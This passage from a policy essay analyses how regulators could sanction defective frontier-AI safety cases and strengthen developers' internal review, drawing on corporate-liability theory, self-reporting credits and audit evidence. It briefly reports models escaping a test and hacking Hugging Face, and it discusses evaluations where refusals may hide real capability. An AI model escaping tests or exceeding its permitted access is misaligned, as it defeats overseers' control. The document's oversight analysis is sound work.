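A judge may be too slow while a model is helping an attacker, although American courts can issue temporary orders within hours. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and require a judge's approval for a longer suspension. In the example, a mistaken order would then cost $140 million instead of $900 million before someone independent reviewed it.

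### Whether a defective safety case is enough

Suppose an enforcer discovers that the developer changed a figure in its report from 31% to 13% and released the model. The developer's own framework requires extra safeguards at 20%, which the developer didn't add. The public has lost its reason for believing that the model is safe. Under an acceptance regime this would normally be enough to withdraw permission, because the developer has to prove that the model is safe. Under the American proposals it would not be enough, because the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, and evidence that the developer lied doesn't prove that by itself.

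The FRONTIER Act may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to mass casualties or great damage. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a catastrophe that may still be far off. The true score of 31%, together with the missing safeguards, could then support an emergency order. The developer would reply that Congress must have intended the word "imminent" to have some effect, and that a test score doesn't show that an attack is near, and a court might well agree.

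A candid but weak safety case is harder to deal with. If the developer openly reports that it never tried to overcome the model's refusals, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The Secretary would have little evidence to support an order, and the developer would have little reason to produce any. Anthropic's draft has the same gap. In Europe, the Commission could ask the provider to run the missing tests and restrict the model if the provider refused, but it would have to show that the restriction was proportionate to the breach.

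Legislators could close much of this gap by adopting the DMV's approach. A material misrepresentation, or an omission that prevented proper review, would be a ground for a freeze. The developer could keep serving existing customers but could not release a new model, add features or publish the weights until an outside reviewer had repeated the disputed tests. The government would not need to prove that a catastrophe was approaching, and a developer with a safe model could end the freeze by cooperating with the tests.

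### Users, powerful developers and open weights

Suspending a model also hurts people who had nothing to do with the safety case. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to its suspended model. The new filter introduced as a remedy also blocked more harmless requests. CyberScoop expected the restrictions to make Fable 5 less useful for defending computer systems, work that the government presumably wanted to protect.

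A regulator can reduce this harm by stopping only what the defect concerns. FRONTIER Act orders could apply to particular users, purposes or features, so the Secretary could switch off the laboratory-planning tool and leave the rest of the model available. Customers may also be able to fall back on an older model, as Anthropic's could in June. But a partial order is useful only if the regulator knows what is dangerous, and it may not be able to tell from a defective safety case.

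A regulator may not dare to stop a developer whose model runs in hospitals, banks and government offices. Nuclear regulators showed similar reluctance at Davis-Besse, where senior officials overrode their staff and let the plant keep running. Cruise was easier to stop because its passengers could take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi. The Fable 5 order shows that a government can stop a leading model in an evening, but also that it may not explain its reasons. Setting the consequences in advance would help with both reluctance and unexplained orders. If the law automatically froze new releases when a developer missed a deadline for correcting a material defect, officials wouldn't need the courage to impose a freeze, and they would have to justify lifting it.

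None of these powers can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, and by default would extend to modified versions of the model. It could make the developer take down its own copy, but could not remove the copies already on thousands of private computers, including some in countries where American orders have no force.

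For these models, the regulator has to decide before publication, because a developer that releases weights based on a false 5% score can't undo the release by correcting the report. A regulator could require an accepted safety case for releasing weights even if it required none for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers. It could also make the developer run the model on its own servers for several months first, so that the model could still be withdrawn if a defect were found. These requirements would delay researchers and small companies that rely on open weights, and some developers would publish from abroad.

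## Whether sanctions change internal review

Fines, bans and suspensions come after a developer has submitted a defective safety case. Their larger purpose is to get the developer's own reviewers to catch the next defect before submission. Internal reviewers can do this most easily because they already have the logs, the model and access to the people who ran the tests. But the threat of a sanction can also lead a company to keep its doubts out of writing, which would make its safety cases appear to have fewer problems even as its reviews got worse.

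### What a fined developer might do

Suppose an enforcer fines the developer in the invented example because a manager gave the internal reviewers one afternoon instead of two weeks. The obvious remedy is to make the two weeks a fixed stage that no manager can shorten. The company could also let the reviewers refuse approval and move them out of the project head's department, so that the person who wants the launch no longer influences their pay. These changes depend on each other. Without the power to stop the launch, reviewers could spend the full two weeks on the safety case and still only write a memo. A veto would be of little use if they had just one afternoon, because they would probably never open the results file.

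The same fine could also make the review worse. The best evidence against the company was an evaluator's written warning that refusals might be hiding real ability, so a manager may ask staff to raise such worries by phone in future. The company could also have its lawyers commission the extra test. In the United States, conversations held to obtain legal advice are generally privileged, so an enforcer might never see how the company discussed the 31% result. Sending the result to a lawyer would not by itself make it privileged, but the enforcer would have to know to ask for it.

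Lawyers may also edit the reviewers' findings. Pao and colleagues advise companies to have their compliance, securities-disclosure and communications teams jointly review all AI-related statements, and to document the factual basis for each claim before making it. Documenting the basis is also good safety practice. The joint review should catch contradictions, but it also gives people whose job is to limit liability a chance to change "the model may be able to help" to "further work could refine this estimate". A developer could keep most of the benefit by letting lawyers comment on a finding while preserving the evaluator's original wording in the file.

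### Why a fine can discourage checking

Under strict liability, a company pays for its employees' violations no matter how careful it was. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that this can discourage companies from checking on their employees. Checking deters some violations, which lowers the company's expected fines. It also makes an enforcer more likely to discover the violations that still happen, because checking leaves evidence in company files that the enforcer can subpoena. If the added detection raises expected fines by more than the deterrence lowers them, the company saves money by not checking.

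Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give a simple example. Without monitoring, employees commit five violations, and the government detects each with a probability of one in five. With monitoring, they commit three, and the probability rises to one in two. If F is the fine for each violation, the company expects to pay:

Without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F

With monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

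Monitoring prevents two violations but raises the company's expected fines by half. A larger fine doesn't help, since doubling it doubles the expected fines both with and without monitoring, which widens the gap between them. This problem arises even when liability doesn't depend on what anyone knew, unlike the incentive to avoid tests and plead ignorance.

The result depends on the numbers. In a variation by Arlen and Kraakman, monitoring cuts violations from five to two and raises the probability of detection only to one in three. Expected fines then fall from F to two-thirds of F, so a company will monitor if that costs less than a third of F. But because preventing three violations saves the company only a third of one fine, it will monitor less than would be best for society.

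How well the argument fits AI depends on when the check takes place. If reviewers find the 240 refusals before the developer files its report, the developer can rerun the test and file an accurate report. There is no violation to detect, and a strict fine gives the company a good reason to pay for the review. The argument is much stronger for checks after filing. A developer that retests last year's model with a better method may discover that a published report is false, and has then produced evidence against itself. The argument also applies when reviewers find a defect and a manager overrules them. So a simple fine may well improve review before a launch but discourage developers from rechecking old reports, and a regulator that wants those reports rechecked has to provide a separate incentive.

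Arlen and Kraakman identify a further weakness of strict liability. Employees may not believe a company that says it checks their work, because they often can't see whether it does. A brokerage can record every call, but its dealers will wonder if anyone listens to the tapes. Similarly, a developer might announce that it will rerun one evaluation in ten and then quietly stop when the team is busy. Evaluators would take the announcement more seriously if the company faced a penalty for skipping the reruns.

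Very large fines also risk weakening internal review. Writing after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on the company might discourage monitoring within professional firms. Because a firm can be destroyed only once, a small laboratory with several hidden defects gains little from finding and fixing one of them if the fine for any one of the others would be enough to close it.

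California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is probably too small on its own to discourage developers from checking their safety cases. They have more reason to worry that their records will support a lawsuit under a different law or a European fine based on turnover.

### Credit for self-reporting

A law can remove the perverse incentive by fining a company much less if it checks its work and reports what it finds. To see how large the reduction must be, we can use Arlen and Kraakman's probabilities and assume that the fine is $100 million per defect and that a $10 million check finds all three remaining defects.

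| Average cost to the company | $100 million fine, no credit | $100 million fine, 80% credit | $500 million fine, 80% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Checks and stays silent | $160 million | $160 million | $760 million |
| Checks and reports | $310 million | $70 million | $310 million |

The company's cheapest choice is not to check if there is no credit, and to check and report if the credit is 80%. A 50% credit would not be enough. Three half-fines come to $150 million, which is what the company would pay on average if it checked and stayed silent, and not checking would cost less. With these figures, the credit has to exceed 70% for checking and reporting to be cheaper than not checking.

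In the middle column, a company that reports pays only $20 million per defect, which may be less than it gained from the defect. Raising the full fine to $500 million solves this problem. The company still does best by checking and reporting, but it now pays $100 million for each defect it reports. Arlen and Kraakman recommend this structure, in which a high penalty falls steeply for a company that has done its duty but never falls to zero. If the law excused such a company completely, the company would pay only the $10 million for the check and would have little reason to prevent the three remaining defects or to launch fewer risky models.

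Someone must also decide whether the company's check was good enough to earn the credit. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts may set the standard too low or too high, and that uncertainty about the standard weakens the incentive to check. But they think even a badly specified duty to check will produce some checking, while strict liability may produce none. In frontier AI, where few standards exist, a regulator could start by requiring a company to keep the original logs and rerun any test that an employee has challenged in writing.

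The US Sentencing Guidelines already offer companies credits this large. Judges calculate a company's fine by multiplying a base amount by a range that depends on how blameworthy the company is. The range starts at one to two times the base. A company that has an effective compliance programme, reports the offence promptly and cooperates can reduce this to between 0.05 and 0.2 times, a cut of 90% or more. Arlen and Kraakman still judged that the guidelines gave companies too little incentive to monitor, investigate and report. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* credits their two articles with helping to bring about deferred prosecution agreements, the kind of deal that Boeing, Cruise and the operator of Davis-Besse made.

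American aviation also has separate agencies for receiving reports of mistakes and for punishing violations. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI developers would work well for honest errors in evaluation, but it shouldn't protect a developer that falsified a score.

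Environmental law provides some field evidence. Since the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, though it can still recover what they gained from the violations. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor records were less likely to follow through. Reducing fines for self-reporting therefore seems to supplement inspection rather than replace it, and to work worst on the companies that most need to improve.

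AI law makes little use of penalty discounts for self-reporting. SB 53 doesn't specify one. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to consider whether a company reported its own breach. Article 101, which matters more to frontier developers, lets the Commission take account of a provider's commitments under the code of practice but doesn't mention self-reporting. The Commission could publish a schedule of discounts for self-reporting, as it already does for companies that confess to cartels.

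### Whether sanctions reduce violations

The theory predicts that sanctions can either strengthen or weaken internal review, so evidence is needed to tell which happens. Most of it covers how often companies offend, rather than how they review their work. A company's recorded offences may fall because its reviewers have improved, but also because it has left a risky line of business or become better at hiding offences.

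Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections and penalties, though few reported enough data to combine. The results for companies include these correlations, where a positive figure means less offending:

| Treatment | Studies combined | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
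|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions, companies compared at one time | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions, companies followed over time | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several treatments together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combination of treatments has an interval that excludes zero, and its correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies. The evidence on regulatory policy is contradictory, since eight further studies compared groups of companies and found a large deterrent effect. Across all categories, 16 of the 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Studies with weaker methods tended to find stronger effects.

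CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on a US Justice Department website, used this review to rate such strategies "Ineffective". That rating is too strong, because an average based on ten studies, with an interval that reaches 0.18, is compatible with either no effect or a useful one. The rating also rests on laws, regulatory policy and punitive sanctions taken separately, and leaves out the combined treatments, which did show an effect. In addition, many studies count offences from official records. Inspectors find offences, so more inspections can raise the recorded number even while companies are behaving better.

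*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the same team's updated analysis, used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Combined treatments again had a consistent deterrent effect on companies and individuals. Regulatory policy was the only single treatment with a significant effect on companies, and only in some analyses. The team recommends consistent inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by a mixture of other measures, which is close to the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite, one of the pyramid's inventors, welcomed the number of useful studies the team had found in his reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), but warned that the studies were too limited for most of the tests. The research organisation 3ie, which grades systematic reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in *What Works?*.

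The evidence is better in workplace safety. In 2016, Emile Tompa and colleagues screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies. They graded the strength of the evidence instead of calculating an average effect, and found strong evidence that inspections ending in a penalty make workplaces safer. Evidence on inspections without penalties was weaker and pointed to no effect. Safety+Health's *Government inspections and fines lead to safer workplaces, researchers claim* quotes the president of the institute behind the review, who concluded that inspections with penalties are "much more effective" than the mere possibility of one.

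In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. Johnson reported in 2020 that publicity can spread the effect to other sites. When the federal workplace regulator issued a press release about a heavily penalised site, violations at nearby sites in the same industry fell by 73%.

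These findings support carrying out inspections and penalising what inspectors find, rather than relying on a high maximum fine that regulators have never imposed. The comparison with AI is limited because researchers can count workplace injuries but not the catastrophes that a better review prevented.

### Reviewers who sign and reviewers whom regulators inspect

Financial audit offers more direct evidence about review itself. An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts, and several countries now require that partner to sign the report by name. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the rule took effect in Britain, and also compared them with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. They found that abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that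 a company's ordinary business doesn't explain and that may disguise its profits, fell significantly in the rule's first year. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors charged higher fees and more often issued qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts.

The qualified reports are the most relevant result because they record a reviewer's objection. Abnormal accruals only measure the quality of the finished accounts. The higher fees might mean that partners did more work or that they wanted more money for taking a personal risk. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, also found that the information available to financial analysts in Britain improved after the rule, partly because audits had improved. This outcome is even further from the review.

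Studies in other countries did not replicate the British result. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, studied the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partner signatures, and compared it with Britain before Britain adopted its own rule. They found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality. When the United States began to publish partners' names, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared affected and unaffected audits before and after the change and found little sign of immediate improvement. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a later American study, describes the earlier findings as mixed.

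One plausible reason is that audit firms and regulators already knew who the partners were, so only the public learned something new from a signature. An AI developer may not have decided who is responsible for a safety case, and a signature rule would force it to decide. The rule could therefore be more useful in AI than in audit, although no study has tested this.

The closest evidence on whether sanctions change internal review comes from a study of audit inspections. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and reports how often their work was inadequate. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) studied audits of companies' internal controls, using differences in the board's criticism between firms and over time. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm later issued more adverse opinions. It issued them to companies whose accounts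 also contained misstatements, which suggests that the auditors were finding real problems instead of just protecting themselves. Fees also rose, which is consistent with the firms doing more work.

The board has an unusual sanction for defects in a firm's quality control. It keeps its criticisms confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. An AI regulator could do the same by inspecting a developer's review process, listing the weaknesses privately and publishing any that remained after the deadline, though six months would suit frontier AI better than 12. The developer would have a reason to be frank with inspectors because it would lose nothing by admitting a weakness it was going to fix. The comparison is imperfect because internal reviewers, unlike auditors, work for the company whose launch they might delay.

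Most of the evidence on personal responsibility in British banking comes from the banks themselves. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought that the Senior Managers Regime had improved individual behaviour. These firms were answering their own supervisor and had already spent money on compliance. Their answers are still informative about paperwork, since managers know whether their responsibilities are now written down. But no published evaluation appears to have measured whether managers challenge weak assurances more often than before. The regime had been in force for two years when TSB's migration failed.

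### What frontier developers have changed

OpenAI now has two overlapping policies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, and the older *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its work on the most serious risks.

OpenAI names its governance framework as the one SB 53 requires it to follow. A complaint like the Midas Project's, which relied on the Preparedness Framework, would now have to be based on a commitment in the governance framework, which promises "appropriate safety mitigations". The ban on false statements could still apply to the Preparedness Framework, because a company can mislead people about catastrophic risk in any document.

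Some of the governance framework's wording is loose. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, for example, which commits it to nothing. Other parts are firm enough to enforce, such as OpenAI's promise to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI also treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer with that rule could not honestly present the 5% score in the invented example as the most the model can achieve.

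OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the governance framework and decides which updates are required, though the safety teams can propose them. Material changes go to two boards, and OpenAI promises to publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Legal control makes sense because the framework's purpose is compliance. It would be more worrying if lawyers also decided what the evaluators had to test.

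Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. SB 53 had taken effect less than eight weeks before. The timing is consistent with the idea that a law against breaking promises leads companies to make fewer of them, but doesn't prove it. The new condition suggests competition was the reason, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. A $1 million fine is also a poor explanation for a decision of this size, although a company might well fear a public lawsuit for breaking its best-known promise.

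Internal review at OpenAI has changed more than either company's policy documents, and no SB 53 fine preceded the change. In September 2026, two months after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced guidelines giving several senior managers a veto over training runs. The incident, the press coverage and the prospect of litigation probably all contributed, but they came at the same time, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each mattered. Only records of vetoes would show whether the managers use them.

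According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's recently enacted S.B. 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. In the invented example, the evaluator's warning about hidden abilities could reach the board this way even though the project head had dismissed it, and a director who received the summary could no longer claim that nobody had mentioned the problem.

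The same summary could be used in court. Pao and colleagues warn that if a disaster lowered the share price, investors could use the reports to argue that the company knew its public account of the risks was false. A cautious manager might therefore discourage reports, or have someone condense "the test is worthless" into "staff raised questions about methodology". Because the reports are anonymised, directors would also struggle to find the author and ask what they meant. Connecticut could reduce these problems by requiring the original reports as an annex and letting directors question staff confidentially through an independent adviser.

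### Whether penalties for broken promises weaken promises

A developer that promises its reviewers two weeks may earn more trust from customers and regulators, and staff may be more willing to work there. If there is no penalty for breaking the promise, the company can make it without much thought. Once a fine applies, the company has to consider how often it will be unable to comply. Suppose it expects one launch in five to be too urgent for a full review. It could leave the promise unchanged and accept some fines, or hire enough reviewers to meet it every time, but changing "two weeks" to "adequate time" would cost the least.

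A fine can be useful if it leads a company to weaken a promise it often breaks. A promise broken for one launch in five misleads anyone who relies on it, and an honest "usually two weeks" would be better. But the fine does harm if the company abandons a promise it would have kept most of the time, because the shorter wording also permits it to stop trying. OpenAI's separate policies could limit that harm. A developer with a single enforceable document might delete its most ambitious commitments, whereas a developer with two can keep them in the one that carries less legal risk, although nobody can enforce them there.

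Researchers could test whether the law is causing developers to weaken their policies by comparing which clauses changed. If developers weakened the parts that SB 53 makes enforceable but kept their commitments on subjects it doesn't cover, such as election interference, fear of penalties would be a likely cause. If they weakened both, competition or a change of opinion would be a better explanation. Researchers could also look at developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, which don't face the fine. With so few companies, the result would be suggestive at best.

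A legislature can limit the damage by setting minimum requirements for review. If the law required two weeks for reviewing a dangerous-capability test, no developer could avoid the requirement by rewriting its framework, and promises beyond the minimum would matter less. However, the fixed period would sometimes be too long or too short. A legislature could also let a developer depart from its framework if it publishes the departure and its reasons before the launch, and fine it only for departing in secret. This would make ambitious promises less risky. Even if a developer departed from its framework at every launch, its disclosures would show how its review worked in practice.

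Publicizing changes to the framework is a weaker check. As Pao and colleagues explain, New York will require developers to publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. A regulator could also require notice before a weaker version takes effect, so that a company whose commitments stood in the way of a launch couldn't rewrite them first.

### Signs that a regulator could track

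A regulator can't observe the quality of a review directly, but it can collect the traces that a good one leaves.

| Sign | What good review would produce | How a developer could game it | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches delayed by reviewers | Occasional delays, with reasons in writing | Announce an early date internally, then "delay" to the real one | Compare the dates with customer contracts and computing reservations |
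| Objections recorded and resolved | Serious objections, each with a reasoned answer | Log trivial objections and raise the serious ones by phone | Interview staff privately, including people who have left |
| Errors self-reported | Reports of important errors soon after staff find them | Report typing mistakes and call real corrections "updates" | Compare the date of each report with the test logs |
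| Defects found later by outsiders | Few that the developer's reviewers had missed | Give outsiders little time or access | Record what access they had, and choose some of them itself |

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses, as well as cases where their review procedures failed or they did not use them. A company that reports no such failures is probably not looking for them. The paper also suggests that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others, which would give companies a reason to take part.

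None of these numbers means much by itself. If staff record twice as many objections after a fine, the safety cases may have become worse, or staff may have become less afraid to object. Self-reported errors should rise at first if a credit for reporting works, so a regulator that treated the rise as bad news would punish the behaviour it had asked for. The counts will also be small. If good reviewers would delay one launch in four and a developer launches four models a year, there is a 32% chance that they will delay none that year, so a year without delays isn't strong evidence of a weak review.

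Comparing the defects that outside reviewers find with the developer's own review records is more informative than looking at either alone. Suppose outside reviewers find 15 defects in drafts of several safety cases, and time-stamped records show that the developer's reviewers had already found 10 of them. Internal review caught two-thirds of the defects the outsiders found. If the figure rises to 12 out of 15 the following year, the review has probably improved, although with such small numbers the change could easily be luck. The measure overstates how well internal review works if both groups overlook the same defects.

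Planted errors avoid part of this problem, because the regulator knows what the reviewers ought to find. Airports test their security the same way, by sending inspectors through with imitation weapons. With the developer's cooperation, a regulator could alter a score in a draft safety case, or describe an old version of the model as the current one, and see whether the reviewers noticed before they were told. Reviewers would become more suspicious of drafts in general, which would be good. But the method tests only for errors the regulator can think of, so it would reveal little about whether reviewers can spot a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before.

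A regulator should use these signs to choose where to inspect and should not fine developers for any of them. A developer that is fined whenever its count of objections falls will invent objections. It gains nothing by inventing them if a fall in the count only leads an inspector to open its files.
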